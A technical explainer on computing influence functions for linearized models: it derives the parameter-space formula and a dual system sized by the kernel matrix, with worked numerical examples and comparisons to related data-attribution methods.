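# Computing influence functions with a dataset-sized kernel matrix

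## What is an influence function, and why is it expensive to compute?

An influence function estimates how a trained machine-learning model would change if its developers removed some training examples or changed their weight. The estimate needs only the trained model and the data, with no retraining. The idea comes from robust statistics. Frank Hampel's *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974) treats it as essentially the first derivative of an estimator, which measures how fast a fitted quantity changes as one data point gains a little weight. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought the idea to modern machine learning.

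The usual calculation solves a system of linear equations with one unknown for every model parameter, and a neural network has millions of parameters or more. For models that train almost like linear ones, *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models* (Sun and Valaee, 2026) derives the same estimate from a system whose size depends on the size of the training set rather than the number of parameters.

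Influence functions address the question of which training examples led a model to make a given prediction, and what it would predict without them. The direct test is to delete an example, retrain the model and compare the predictions. Doing this for every example requires as many training runs as there are examples, which *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes is typically infeasible.

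Influence functions can help explain a model's behaviour. Koh and Liang trained a simple classifier to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital, after dropping 20 of the 24 young children from the data so that three of the remaining four were readmissions. The model then misjudged many children in the test set. The cause was not obvious from the learned weights, since 14 of the 127 input features had a larger weight than the one marking a patient as a child. It could be found from the influence scores for one misjudged child, where the four training children scored 30 to 40 times as high as the next most influential patients. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses the same kind of estimate to relate a robot's performance to its training data.

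The other main use is machine unlearning, which means removing data from a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on that data. Unlearning is more demanding than explanation because it requires the new parameters themselves. An explanation often requires only the correct ranking of examples, which stays the same if every influence estimate is off by the same positive factor.

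### The parameter-space formula

Let $n$ be the number of training examples $(x_i, y_i)$, $C$ the number of outputs the model $f$ gives per example (ten for a ten-class classifier), and $p$ the number of parameters, which form a vector $\theta$. Training minimizes the average loss

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i(\theta),\qquad L_i(\theta)=\ell\big(f(x_i,\theta),y_i\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

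where $\ell$ measures the error on one example and the second term, the regularizer, penalizes large parameters with strength $\lambda>0$. Call the minimizer $\theta^*$. Now divide the examples into a removed set $F$ of size $m$ and a retained set $R$ with the rest. The goal is $\theta_R$, the minimizer of the average loss over $R$ alone.

Koh and Liang derived the formula for a single removed example, and Sun and Valaee extended it to groups. The derivation begins by putting an adjustable extra weight $\varepsilon$ on the removed examples:

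$$L(\theta,\varepsilon)=L(\theta)+\varepsilon\sum_{i\in F}L_i(\theta).$$

At $\varepsilon=0$ this is the original loss. At $\varepsilon=-1/n$ the losses on the removed examples cancel, leaving $(n-m)/n$ times the average loss over $R$. This constant factor doesn't change the minimizer, so the minimizer is exactly $\theta_R$.

Next comes the optimality condition. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so $\nabla L(\theta^*)=0$, and if $\theta(\varepsilon)$ denotes the minimizer of the reweighted loss, the gradient of $L(\cdot,\varepsilon)$ is zero there too. Expanding that second gradient to first order around $\theta^*$ gives

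$$0\approx\nabla L(\theta^*,\varepsilon)+\nabla^2L(\theta^*,\varepsilon)\,\big(\theta(\varepsilon)-\theta^*\big).$$

Because $\nabla L(\theta^*)=0$, the first term shrinks to $\varepsilon g$, where $g=\sum_{i\in F}\nabla L_i(\theta^*)$ is the summed gradient of the removed examples. Solving for the parameter change and setting $\varepsilon=-1/n$ yields

$$\theta_R-\theta^*\approx\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}g.$$

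Here $H=\nabla^2L(\theta^*,-1/n)$ is the Hessian, the $p$-by-$p$ matrix of second derivatives, of the loss without the removed examples. If $m/n$ is small, the Hessian of the full loss can replace $H$. When $m=1$, this substitution gives Koh and Liang's formula.

A toy case shows the difference between the two Hessians. Let the model be a single number $\theta$, fitted to the values 1, 2, 3 and 10 with loss $\tfrac12(\theta-y)^2$ and no regularizer. The minimizer is the mean, 4. Removing the 10 lowers the mean to 2, so the true change is −2. The removed example's gradient at 4 is −6. The formula predicts a change of −1.5 with the full Hessian, which equals 1, and −2 with the Hessian of the retained examples, which equals 3/4. The second estimate is exact because the loss is quadratic, so a first-order expansion of its gradient has no error. For other losses an error remains, and it tends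 to grow as the removed examples affect the fit more.

Most users care about a prediction more than about the parameters. The chain rule supplies that step. For a test input $x_t$,

$$f(x_t,\theta_R)-f(x_t,\theta^*)\approx\nabla f(x_t,\theta^*)\,(\theta_R-\theta^*),$$

and the change in the test loss $L_t$ is likewise about $\tfrac1n\nabla L_t(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}g$. A positive value means that removal would raise the loss, so the removed examples were helping. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) gives scores the same sign and reads them in terms of confidence: if an example has a positive score, the model should become less confident in its prediction without it.

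The inverse Hessian accounts for how strongly the other training examples constrain the model in each direction. If an example's gradient points in a direction that the rest of the data barely constrain, removing the example changes the model a lot. Comparing gradients without the inverse Hessian ignores this effect. When Koh and Liang did so for a classifier that separates handwritten 1s from 7s, every training image with the test image's label appeared helpful and every other image appeared harmful, although many images with the same label were in fact harmful.

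### What the formula assumes

If training stops early, $\nabla L(\theta^*)$ is not zero, and the term that dropped out of the expansion has to be kept. The formula also requires second derivatives and an invertible Hessian. Strong convexity, meaning that the loss curves upward by at least some fixed amount in every direction, guarantees that the Hessian is invertible. It also gives each training set a single minimizer, without which "the retrained model" would be ambiguous. When $\ell$ is convex in the parameters, the regularizer makes the loss strongly convex by adding $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue of the Hessian.

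Neural networks generally violate these conditions because their loss is not convex in the parameters and developers rarely train them until the gradient vanishes. Koh and Liang tested the formula on a convolutional network for handwritten digits that had only 2,616 parameters and had not converged after 500,000 iterations. Its Hessian was not positive definite, so they added 0.01 to the diagonal. Across the 100 most influential examples, predicted and actual changes in test loss still had a correlation of 0.86. This is good evidence for a network of that size, although they measured the actual changes by continuing training from the existing parameters without the example, not by retraining from scratch. For large language models, the studies cited in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) found that influence estimates can match the effects of real interventions only weakly.

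### Why the Hessian is the obstacle

Statisticians in the 1970s and 1980s could compute influence exactly because their problems were tiny. Koh and Liang mention one from 1980 with 24 examples and 10 parameters, for which the Hessian has 100 entries. One of the networks in Sun and Valaee's experiments classifies handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset. It has three hidden layers of 1,024 units and about 2.9 million parameters, which is small by current standards. Stored as 32-bit numbers, the parameters fill 12 megabytes, but the Hessian has about 8.5 trillion entries and would fill about 34 terabytes. Forming and inverting it takes on the order of $np^2+p^3$ operations, and $p^3$ alone is about $2.5\times10^{19}$.

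Fortunately, the formula never uses the Hessian by itself, only the vector $H^{-1}g$, and one can find that vector from products of $H$ with other vectors. Pearlmutter (1993), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, showed how to compute such a Hessian-vector product without building the matrix. The Hessian describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move, so moving them a small distance $r$ along a vector $v$ changes the gradient by roughly $rHv$. One could subtract two gradients and divide by $r$, but when $r$ is tiny the subtraction loses numerical precision. Pearlmutter took the limit analytically instead:

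$$Hv=\frac{\partial}{\partial r}\nabla L(\theta+rv)\Big|_{r=0}.$$

Differentiating each line of the gradient computation gives a procedure that computes $Hv$ exactly. This procedure takes about as much computation as one more gradient, and automatic differentiation software can now derive it.

Conjugate gradient, an iterative solver for linear systems, does the rest. To find the $s$ that satisfies $Hs=g/n$, it minimizes the quadratic function

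$$\tfrac12 s^\top Hs-\tfrac1n s^\top g,$$

whose gradient, $Hs-g/n$, is zero exactly at the solution. The solver starts from a guess, usually $s=0$, and measures the remaining gap $g/n-Hs$. It then moves along a direction that combines this gap with the previous direction, chosen so that the new step does not undo earlier progress, and it repeats until the gap is small enough. Each iteration takes one Hessian-vector product. In exact arithmetic the solver finishes within $p$ iterations, and in practice far fewer usually give a good answer. Storage falls from $p^2$ numbers to a handful of vectors of length $p$, which for the MNIST network means tens of megabytes on top of what a gradient computation needs anyway.

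This solves the storage problem, but the computation is still slow. Every Hessian-vector product passes all the retained examples forward and backward through the whole network, which takes time proportional to $np$. To explain a prediction, one can solve once for $H^{-1}\nabla L_t(\theta^*)$, using the full Hessian, and then take its inner product with the gradient of each training example, so one solve per test example scores the entire training set. This shortcut doesn't work for unlearning, because each deletion request brings a new $g$, and a new $H$ as well if the request is large. Sun and Valaee point out that an exact solve can take more computation than retraining, which defeats the purpose of the estimate. Approximate inverse-Hessian methods are faster, but they add their own error to a quantity that is already an estimate.

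### The Jacobian, the linearization and the kernel

Sun and Valaee keep the solve exact and change the unknowns. Their derivation rests on the first derivatives of the model's outputs. Fix a reference point $\theta_0$ in parameter space, typically the values at which training starts. The Jacobian $J$ collects the derivative of every training output with respect to every parameter:

$$J_{(i,c),k}=\frac{\partial f_c(x_i,\theta_0)}{\partial\theta_k}.$$

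It has $nC$ rows and $p$ columns. Each row is the gradient of one output on one example, and measures how sensitive that output is to each parameter.

The linearization of the model is its first-order Taylor approximation around $\theta_0$:

$$f^{\text{lin}}(x,\theta)=f(x,\theta_0)+\nabla f(x,\theta_0)\,(\theta-\theta_0).$$

This function is linear in the change in the parameters but usually not in the input $x$, so it can still represent a complicated relation between images and labels. Because of this linearity, any loss that is convex in the outputs is also convex in the parameters. Adding a regularizer makes the loss strongly convex; Sun and Valaee penalize $\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$, which centres the regularizer on $\theta_0$. One can therefore train the linearization to convergence, even though the original network's loss is not convex in its parameters. A model is linearizable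 if its parameters and outputs stay close to those of its linearization throughout training.

The kernel matrix holds the inner products of all the rows of the Jacobian:

$$K=JJ^\top.$$

The kernel matrix $K=JJ^\top$ has $nC$ rows and $nC$ columns, regardless of the number of parameters. An entry is large when two outputs depend on the same parameters in the same way. The entries determine how much a gradient descent step that corrects one output also changes the others. Let $u$ be the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to the training outputs. Leaving the regularizer aside, a step of size $\eta$ on the linearized model's loss changes the parameters by $-\eta J^\top u$, so the outputs change by $-\eta JJ^\top u=-\eta Ku$.

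The function that supplies its entries is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced to describe how networks learn:

$$k(x,x')=\nabla f(x,\theta_0)\,\nabla f(x',\theta_0)^\top.$$

For two inputs, the kernel returns a $C$-by-$C$ block of $K$. In a finite network, its values depend on the random draw of the initial parameters, and Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, call this version the empirical kernel. As the hidden layers grow wider, the randomness averages out. Jacot and colleagues proved that the kernel of a fully connected network then approaches a fixed function, called the analytical kernel, which stays constant during training. This function depends only on the network's depth, its nonlinearity and the variance of its initial parameters. A layer-by-layer recursion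 computes it without using individual parameters, so $K$ remains a finite matrix even for a network with infinitely many parameters.

In Sun and Valaee's MNIST experiment, the training set has 2,000 images and the model has ten outputs, so the kernel matrix has 20,000 rows, compared with 2.9 million for the Hessian.

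## How can influence be computed from a dataset-sized kernel matrix?

The Hessian has one row per parameter because it covers every direction in which the parameters could move. A linearized model with few training examples uses only a small share of these directions. Its training outputs depend on the parameters through the $nC$ rows of the Jacobian, so a move perpendicular to all of these rows changes no training output. The dual derivation leaves out such moves and solves for $nC$ coefficients, one for each row, instead of $p$ parameter changes.

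### Every solution is a combination of output gradients

The linearized model has the loss

$$\hat L(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f^{\text{lin}}(x_i,\theta),y_i\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2 .$$

From here on, $\theta^*$ is the minimizer of this loss, and $\theta_R$ is the minimizer of the same loss averaged over the retained examples only. Let $u$ hold the derivatives of the average error with respect to the $nC$ training outputs, taken at $\theta^*$. By the chain rule, the error has the parameter gradient $J^\top u$. The gradient of the whole loss is zero at the minimum, so

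$$J^\top u+\lambda(\theta^*-\theta_0)=0,\qquad\text{hence}\qquad \theta^*=\theta_0+J^\top\alpha^*,\quad \alpha^*=-\frac{u}{\lambda}.$$

The trained parameters are therefore the reference point plus a weighted sum of the rows of $J$. Each row's weight is proportional to the slope of the loss at the corresponding output. With squared error, the weight is zero when the output equals its label and grows in magnitude as the fit gets worse.

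The same argument applies to the retained examples. Their solution is $\theta_R=\theta_0+J_R^\top\alpha_R$, where $J_R$ contains only the retained rows. One can also write it with all the rows of $J$ by giving the removed examples a weight of zero. Subtracting the two solutions gives

$$\theta_R-\theta^*=J^\top\Delta\alpha ,$$

where $\Delta\alpha$ is the change in the weights. Sun and Valaee prove this for every nonempty retained set, so it holds however many examples a deletion request covers.

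This is a case of the representer theorem, a standard result about kernel methods. If a loss depends on a function only through its values at the training examples, plus a penalty that grows with the function's norm, then its minimizer is a weighted sum of kernel functions, one centred on each training example. We can prove this for the linearized model by splitting $\theta-\theta_0$ into a part in the span of the rows of $J$ and a part perpendicular to them. The perpendicular part changes no training output but adds to the penalty, so it is zero at the minimizer.

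The penalty in $\hat L$ pulls the parameters toward $\theta_0$, but developers more often use $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, which pulls them toward zero. Sun and Valaee cover that case by setting $\theta_0 = 0$. This loses no accuracy if the model is already linear, because the linearization is then the model itself.

### Changing the unknowns

Now substitute $\theta=\theta^*+J^\top\Delta\alpha$ into the loss. The training outputs become

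$$f^{\text{lin}}(X,\theta)=f^{\text{lin}}(X,\theta^*)+JJ^\top\Delta\alpha=f^{\text{lin}}(X,\theta^*)+K\Delta\alpha ,$$

with $X$ standing for all the training inputs. The distance from the reference point is $\theta-\theta_0=J^\top(\alpha^*+\Delta\alpha)$, so its square is $(\alpha^*+\Delta\alpha)^\top K(\alpha^*+\Delta\alpha)$. The retained loss, as a function of the new unknowns, is

$$\tilde L_R(\Delta\alpha)=\frac{1}{n-m}\sum_{i\in R}\ell\big(f^{\text{lin}}(x_i,\theta^*)+K_i\Delta\alpha,\;y_i\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}(\alpha^*+\Delta\alpha)^\top K(\alpha^*+\Delta\alpha),$$

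where $K_i$ is the set of $C$ rows of $K$ that belong to example $i$. The Jacobian now appears only inside $K$. Building $K$ may still require a pass over all the parameters, but after that the number of parameters plays no part in the solve.

Sun and Valaee prove that this substitution preserves the minimizer if $\ell$ is convex in the model's outputs, $\lambda$ is positive, and $J$ has full row rank, which means that no row is a linear combination of the others. Under these conditions, for every nonempty retained set, the loss over $\theta$ and the loss over $\Delta\alpha$ each have exactly one minimizer, and the map $\theta=\theta^*+J^\top\Delta\alpha$ takes the minimizer over $\Delta\alpha$ to the minimizer over $\theta$.

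Squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, both meet the convexity condition. The rank condition requires $nC\le p$, because a matrix with $p$ columns has at most $p$ independent rows. The MNIST network from the previous section easily satisfies this inequality, but the inequality doesn't guarantee full row rank. If the training set contains the same image twice, both copies produce the same rows, and $J$ lacks full row rank however many parameters the network has.

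The rank condition makes the coefficients $\Delta\alpha$ unique. The parameter change is unique even without it, because convexity and the positive penalty determine $\theta_R$ and therefore $J^\top\Delta\alpha$. If the rows of $J$ are dependent, some nonzero vector $w$ satisfies $J^\top w=0$, and adding $w$ to $\Delta\alpha$ changes neither the parameters nor any output. For example, if the training set contains two copies of an image, we can shift weight from one copy to the other without any effect. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023), in *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, prove the corresponding fact for kernel regression: adding any vector that $K$ maps to zero to the coefficients leaves the fitted function unchanged at every input, including inputs outside the training set.

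### The Newton step

The previous section derived influence by changing the weight of the removed examples. The same estimate is a single Newton step on the retained loss. A Newton step replaces the loss with the quadratic that has the same value, gradient and curvature at the starting point, then moves to its minimum. The two descriptions agree because the gradient of the full loss is zero at $\theta^*$, so the summed gradients of the removed and retained examples are equal and opposite, and a formula can use either one.

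In the new unknowns, the starting point is $\Delta\alpha=0$. Let $v_R$ be the vector of derivatives of the average retained error with respect to the retained outputs. Its entries are $n/(n-m)$ times the matching entries of $u$, because the average now runs over fewer examples. Let $S$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the same error. It has one $C$-by-$C$ block for each retained example and zeros elsewhere, since the error on one example does not depend on the outputs for another. Write $K_{:R}$ for the columns of $K$ that belong to retained examples and $K_{R:}$ for the corresponding rows. The Newton step solves

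$$\big(K_{:R}\,S\,K_{R:}+\lambda K\big)\,\Delta\alpha=-\big(K_{:R}\,v_R+\lambda K\alpha^*\big).$$

This is a system of $nC$ equations in $nC$ unknowns. Sun and Valaee derive it by repeating the reweighting argument with $\Delta\alpha$ in place of $\theta$. As in parameter space, the step is exact for a quadratic loss but only approximate for other losses, such as cross-entropy.

### The removed examples leave the system

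Part of the answer requires no solving. A removed example has weight zero after retraining, so its coefficient changes by exactly the negative of its old value:

$$\Delta\alpha_F=-\alpha^*_F .$$

Sun and Valaee insert these values and move their contribution to the right-hand side, which leaves $(n-m)C$ unknowns. This system shrinks as the deletion request grows, while the parameter-space system stays the same size. For example, removing 90% of the 2,000 MNIST images leaves 2,000 of the 20,000 unknowns.

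The matrix of their reduced system is, up to the constant $(n-m)/n$,

$$K_{RR}\,S\,K_{RR}+\lambda K_{RR},$$

where $K_{RR}$ holds the kernel values between retained examples. Sun and Valaee solve the system in this form with conjugate gradient. Their equations permit one more simplification, which they do not make.

### A factor of the kernel matrix cancels

Every term of the full Newton system begins with $K$. To make this visible, let $E$ be the matrix that takes a vector of retained entries and fills in zeros for the removed ones, so that $K_{:R}=KE$. The system then reads

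$$K\Big[\big(E\,S\,K_{R:}+\lambda I\big)\Delta\alpha+E\,v_R+\lambda\alpha^*\Big]=0 .$$

If $K$ is invertible, the expression in the brackets must be zero. Its rows for the removed examples reduce to $\lambda(\Delta\alpha_F+\alpha^*_F)=0$. This is the value that Sun and Valaee insert, so fixing these coefficients in advance adds no approximation to the Newton step. The rows for the retained examples give

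$$\big(\lambda I+S K_{RR}\big)\,\Delta\alpha_R=S\,K_{RF}\,\alpha^*_F+\frac{\lambda m}{n-m}\,\alpha^*_R .$$

Multiplying both sides by $\frac{n-m}{n}K_{RR}$ recovers Sun and Valaee's reduced system. On the right-hand side, $K_{RF}\alpha^*_F$ is what the removed examples contributed to the retained outputs before the removal. Removing this contribution changes the slope of the error on the retained examples, which $S$ measures, and the retained weights adjust in response. The term in $\alpha^*_R$ appears only because the loss is now averaged over fewer examples.

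This simpler system does not need the rank condition. Neither $S$ nor $K_{RR}$ has a negative eigenvalue, so their product has none either, and every eigenvalue of $\lambda I+SK_{RR}$ is at least $\lambda$. The system therefore has exactly one solution, even if the training set contains duplicates. That solution also satisfies the original equations, so it gives the correct parameter change.

The simpler matrix is also better conditioned. The condition number of a symmetric positive definite matrix is its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest, and the number of conjugate gradient iterations grows, at worst, with the square root of this ratio. For half the squared error, $S$ is the identity matrix divided by $n-m$, so the condition number of Sun and Valaee's matrix is that of the simpler matrix multiplied by that of $K_{RR}$. Suppose the eigenvalues of $K_{RR}/(n-m)$ range from 0.0001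 to 10, and $\lambda$ is 0.01. The condition number is then about 1,000 for the simpler matrix and about 100 million for Sun and Valaee's, which in the worst case needs roughly 300 times as many iterations. The difference may be smaller in practice, because errors along directions where $K_{RR}$ is nearly zero hardly affect the parameters or the outputs, and a user can stop before the solver has removed them.

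With other losses, $SK_{RR}$ is usually not symmetric, and conjugate gradient requires a symmetric matrix. The square root of $S$ solves this problem. Writing $b$ for the right-hand side of the simpler system, the solution is

$$\Delta\alpha_R=\frac1\lambda\Big[b-S^{1/2}\big(\lambda I+S^{1/2}K_{RR}S^{1/2}\big)^{-1}S^{1/2}K_{RR}\,b\Big].$$

The matrix to invert is now symmetric, and its eigenvalues are still at least $\lambda$. This version also avoids inverting $S$, which has no inverse for the usual cross-entropy loss. Adding the same number to all of an example's class scores leaves that loss unchanged, so each block of $S$ has a zero eigenvalue.

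### The two spaces give the same estimate

One can check the dual system against the parameter-space formula with the push-through identity:

$$\big(\lambda I+J_R^\top S J_R\big)^{-1}J_R^\top=J_R^\top\big(\lambda I+S K_{RR}\big)^{-1}.$$

The inverse on the left has $p$ rows, and the one on the right has $(n-m)C$ rows. The identity holds because $(\lambda I+J_R^\top SJ_R)J_R^\top$ and $J_R^\top(\lambda I+SJ_RJ_R^\top)$ both equal $\lambda J_R^\top+J_R^\top SJ_RJ_R^\top$.

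The closely related Woodbury identity expresses the whole $p$-by-$p$ inverse through the smaller one:

$$\big(\lambda I+J_R^\top SJ_R\big)^{-1}=\frac1\lambda\Big[I-J_R^\top\big(\lambda I+SK_{RR}\big)^{-1}SJ_R\Big].$$

For the linearized model, the parameter-space Newton step is

$$\theta_R-\theta^*\approx-\big(\lambda I+J_R^\top SJ_R\big)^{-1}\big(J_R^\top v_R+\lambda J^\top\alpha^*\big).$$

We can split $J^\top\alpha^*$ into its retained and removed parts. Applying the push-through identity to the retained part and the Woodbury identity to the removed part turns this expression into $J^\top\Delta\alpha$, with the same coefficients as before. Parameter-space influence and dual influence are therefore the same estimate for a linearized model, so switching to the kernel matrix doesn't change the error relative to retraining. If implementations of the two give different results on such a model,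 the cause is rounding or a solver that stopped early.

### From coefficients to parameters, outputs and loss

Once the solver has found $\Delta\alpha$, the new parameters are approximately $\theta^*+J^\top\Delta\alpha$. Machine unlearning needs these parameters. Automatic differentiation can compute $J^\top\Delta\alpha$ without storing $J$, by weighting the training outputs with $\Delta\alpha$ and taking the gradient of their sum.

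Explaining a prediction does not require the parameters. For a test input $x_t$,

$$f^{\text{lin}}(x_t,\theta_R)-f^{\text{lin}}(x_t,\theta^*)\approx K(x_t,X)\,\Delta\alpha ,$$

where $K(x_t,X)$ contains the kernel values between the test input and all the training inputs. This step adds no error, since the linearized model's outputs are linear in $\Delta\alpha$. One solve serves any number of test inputs. Each further input needs only its kernel values and one matrix-vector product.

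Sun and Valaee approximate the change in test loss to first order by multiplying the slope of the loss by the change in the output. They count the penalty as part of the loss on each test example, which adds $\lambda\alpha^{*\top}K\Delta\alpha$ to every estimate. This amount is the same for all test examples, so a user who cares only about prediction error can leave it out. Evaluating the loss directly at the predicted new outputs avoids the first-order approximation.

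### A calculation with two training examples

A model with three parameters and one output is small enough to work through by hand. Let the model be linear with reference point zero, so that its gradient at an input is the input's feature vector. The training set has two examples:

- features $(1,0,1)$ with label 1
- features $(0,1,1)$ with label 0

The loss is half the summed squared error plus half the squared norm of the parameters. The penalty stays fixed when an example leaves, and $\lambda=1$. The kernel matrix holds the inner products of the two feature vectors:

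$$K=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

With this loss, $u$ is the vector of outputs minus labels, and the outputs are $K\alpha^*$. The condition $\alpha^*=-u$ becomes $(K+I)\alpha^*=(1,0)^\top$, so $\alpha^*=(3/8,-1/8)$. The parameters are $\tfrac38(1,0,1)-\tfrac18(0,1,1)=(3/8,-1/8,1/4)$. For a test input with features $(1,1,0)$, the model predicts $3/8-1/8=0.25$.

Now remove the example with label 0. In parameter space, the Hessian of the retained loss is the identity plus the outer product of $(1,0,1)$ with itself. The removed example's output was 1/8 and its label 0, so its gradient is $\tfrac18(0,1,1)$. The parameter change $s$ satisfies

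$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0&1\\0&1&0\\1&0&2\end{pmatrix}s=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1/8\\1/8\end{pmatrix},\qquad s=\begin{pmatrix}-1/24\\1/8\\1/12\end{pmatrix}.$$

At $(1,1,0)$ this changes the prediction by $-1/24+1/8=1/12$, from 0.25 to 0.333.

The dual calculation has a single unknown. The removed example's coefficient rises by 1/8, from −1/8 to zero. For the retained example, $K_{RR}=2$, $K_{RF}=1$ and $S=1$. The term in $\alpha_R^*$ vanishes because the penalty is fixed, so the system is

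$$(1+2)\,\Delta\alpha_R=1\cdot\left(-\tfrac18\right),\qquad \Delta\alpha_R=-\tfrac1{24}.$$

Without the cancellation, the equation would be $6\,\Delta\alpha_R=-\tfrac14$. The test input has a kernel value of 1 with each training input, so the prediction changes by $-1/24+1/8=1/12$, as before. The weighted sum of feature vectors, $-\tfrac1{24}(1,0,1)+\tfrac18(0,1,1)$, also gives $s$.

Retraining confirms both answers. With only the example labelled 1, the coefficient solves $(2+1)\alpha=1$, so the parameters are $(1/3,0,1/3)$ and the prediction is 1/3.

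### Averaging changes the penalty

Sun and Valaee average the error over the training set, whereas the example above sums it. Multiplying their loss by the number of examples, $n$, gives the summed error plus $n\lambda/2$ times the squared distance from $\theta_0$. After $m$ examples are removed, the coefficient becomes $(n-m)\lambda/2$. Retraining with the same $\lambda$ therefore weakens the penalty relative to each remaining example's error. Removing 90% of the data, for example, reduces the effective penalty to a tenth.

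The two-example model shows how large the effect can be. Averaging the error and setting $\lambda=1/2$ gives the same starting model, with the same prediction of 0.25. After the removal, the retained coefficient solves $(2+\tfrac12)\alpha=1$, and the prediction is 0.4 instead of 0.333. The dual system gives the same result when it includes the term in $\alpha^*_R$:

$$\left(\tfrac12+2\right)\Delta\alpha_R=-\tfrac18+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac38=\tfrac1{16},\qquad \Delta\alpha_R=\tfrac1{40}.$$

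The prediction then changes by $1/40+1/8=0.15$. The loss of the example accounts for 0.083 of this, and the weaker penalty for the remaining 0.067.

The side effect is not negligible even for a large dataset, because the removed example's own effect and the effect of the weaker penalty both shrink roughly in proportion to $1/n$. The weaker penalty hardly affects rankings of single examples, since the penalty shifts by the same amount whichever example is removed, but it can noticeably change the size of an estimate and can also change its sign. The term in $\alpha^*_R$ belongs in the estimate if the developer would retrain by running the same code with the same $\lambda$. If the developer would instead hold the penalty fixed, retraining uses $n\lambda/(n-m)$ in place of $\lambda$. The corresponding dual system also uses $n\lambda/(n-m)$ on the left, and the term in $\alpha^*_R$ disappears.

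### Networks of infinite width

After the change of unknowns, every quantity except the parameter vector depends only on kernel values. The formula therefore still works when $J$ has infinitely many columns, as long as a function can compute the entries of $K$. The analytical neural tangent kernel is one such function. With it, the formula gives the changes in an infinitely wide network's outputs and loss, but not the network's new parameters.

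Sun and Valaee also train such networks without parameters. Without a penalty, a gradient descent step changes a linearized model's training outputs by $-\eta Ku$, as in the previous section. The penalty also pulls the outputs back toward their starting values, so the update at step $k$ is

$$f^{(k+1)}=f^{(k)}-\eta\Big(K u^{(k)}+\lambda\big(f^{(k)}-f^{(0)}\big)\Big).$$

One can run this rule with the analytical kernel matrix in place of $K$. Sun and Valaee start from outputs of zero and iterate. The final outputs give $u$, and hence $\alpha^*=-u/\lambda$, and the influence calculation then proceeds as before. If the network ends in a fully connected layer, the analytical kernel is zero between different outputs and identical for each output, so an $n$-by-$n$ matrix holds all the information.

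For a network with one hidden layer, the analytical kernel fits on one line. Take $N$ hidden units that compute $\max(0,w_k\cdot x)$, give each an output weight $a_k$, scale their sum by $\sqrt{2/N}$, and draw all the weights from a standard normal distribution. As $N$ grows, the kernel approaches

$$k(x,x')=\frac{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert x'\rVert}{\pi}\Big[\sin\varphi+2(\pi-\varphi)\cos\varphi\Big],$$

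where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two inputs. For inputs of length one, the value is 2 if they are identical and about 0.318 if they are at right angles.

Suppose the training set has two such perpendicular inputs, with labels 1 and 0 and the same summed loss as before. The test input also has length one and lies halfway between them, so its kernel value with each is about 1.286. The infinitely wide network predicts 0.387. Removing the example labelled 0 raises its coefficient by 0.0358 and lowers the retained example's coefficient by 0.0038. The prediction rises by $1.286\times0.0320\approx0.041$, to 0.429, which matches retraining. The calculation requires solving for one unknown, as in the three-parameter model.

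### Other meanings of "dual" and "kernel"

Several other data attribution methods use these words for different constructions. *Forward-INF* applies "dual" to a swap between training and test examples. It estimates how the prediction on a training example would change if the model also trained on the test example, rather than how the test prediction would change without the training example. *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (Ko, Kang et al., 2024) explains why this works. The influence formula multiplies one gradient by the inverse Hessian and then by the other gradient, and the Hessian is symmetric, so swapping the gradients doesn't change the result.

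Their method updates the trained model on the test example and records how the loss on each training example changes. Training examples then need only forward passes, which are much faster than computing gradients. For one vision model, gradients took up to 10.92 times as long as inference. To test the symmetry, Ko and colleagues compared actual retraining in both directions. For logistic regression on single examples, the correlation was 0.97 or higher on three image datasets. For convolutional networks it ranged from 0.86 to 0.98, but those tests used groups of examples whose share of deliberately wrong labels ran from 0 to 100%, and such large differences between groups make a high correlation easier to reach. The swap saves gradient computations, but the Hessian is still $p$ by $p$, so the number of unknowns stays the same.

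The coefficients in *DualView* (Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues, 2024) are closer to $\alpha^*$. *DualView* replaces a network's last layer with a support vector machine, a classifier that tries to separate the classes by a wide margin, and weights the training examples by the dual variables from the support vector machine's optimization problem. Only examples on or inside the margin have nonzero weights, which keeps the explanations short. The method splits the current prediction into contributions from training examples, whereas influence estimates how the prediction would change if an example were removed.

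Tsai and colleagues study such splits in general. They prove that if scores satisfy five conditions, each training example's score must be the product of a weight specific to that example and a kernel value between the example and the test input. They call these scores generalized representers. The kernel can be the neural tangent kernel. Influence functions also have this form, with a kernel that places the inverse Hessian between the two output gradients.

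In the three-parameter model, an example's contribution under the neural tangent kernel differs from its influence. The two training examples contribute 3/8 and −1/8 to the prediction of 0.25. Dropping the negative contribution leaves 0.375, but retraining without the second example gives 0.333, because the first example's coefficient also changes. Dual influence includes this change. For squared error and a single removal, it reduces to the classical leave-one-out formula, which accounts for the change through leverage, the dependence of an example's prediction on its own label.

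*Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (Zhang, Duan and Zhang, 2026) uses "kernel" in a different sense. It studies how each of several training tasks affects performance on a target task. A list of zeros and ones records which tasks a training run includes, and the kernel measures the similarity of two such lists. Kernel ridge regression is fitted to a sample of task combinations and then predicts performance for any combination, so the kernel matrix has one row for each sampled combination. The method can capture interactions that a sum of separate task effects misses, such as two tasks that help only together. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, the paper reports a residual error of 1.0 for the kernel model and 4.4 for a linear one.

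## How close does the estimate come to retraining a linearized model?

For a linearized model, dual influence gives the same result as a Newton step in parameter space. This matches retraining exactly with squared error, but with cross-entropy it has an error that grows with how far removing the data moves the model's outputs. Many papers use "influence function" to mean a different estimate that takes less compute, which can be far too small under either loss.

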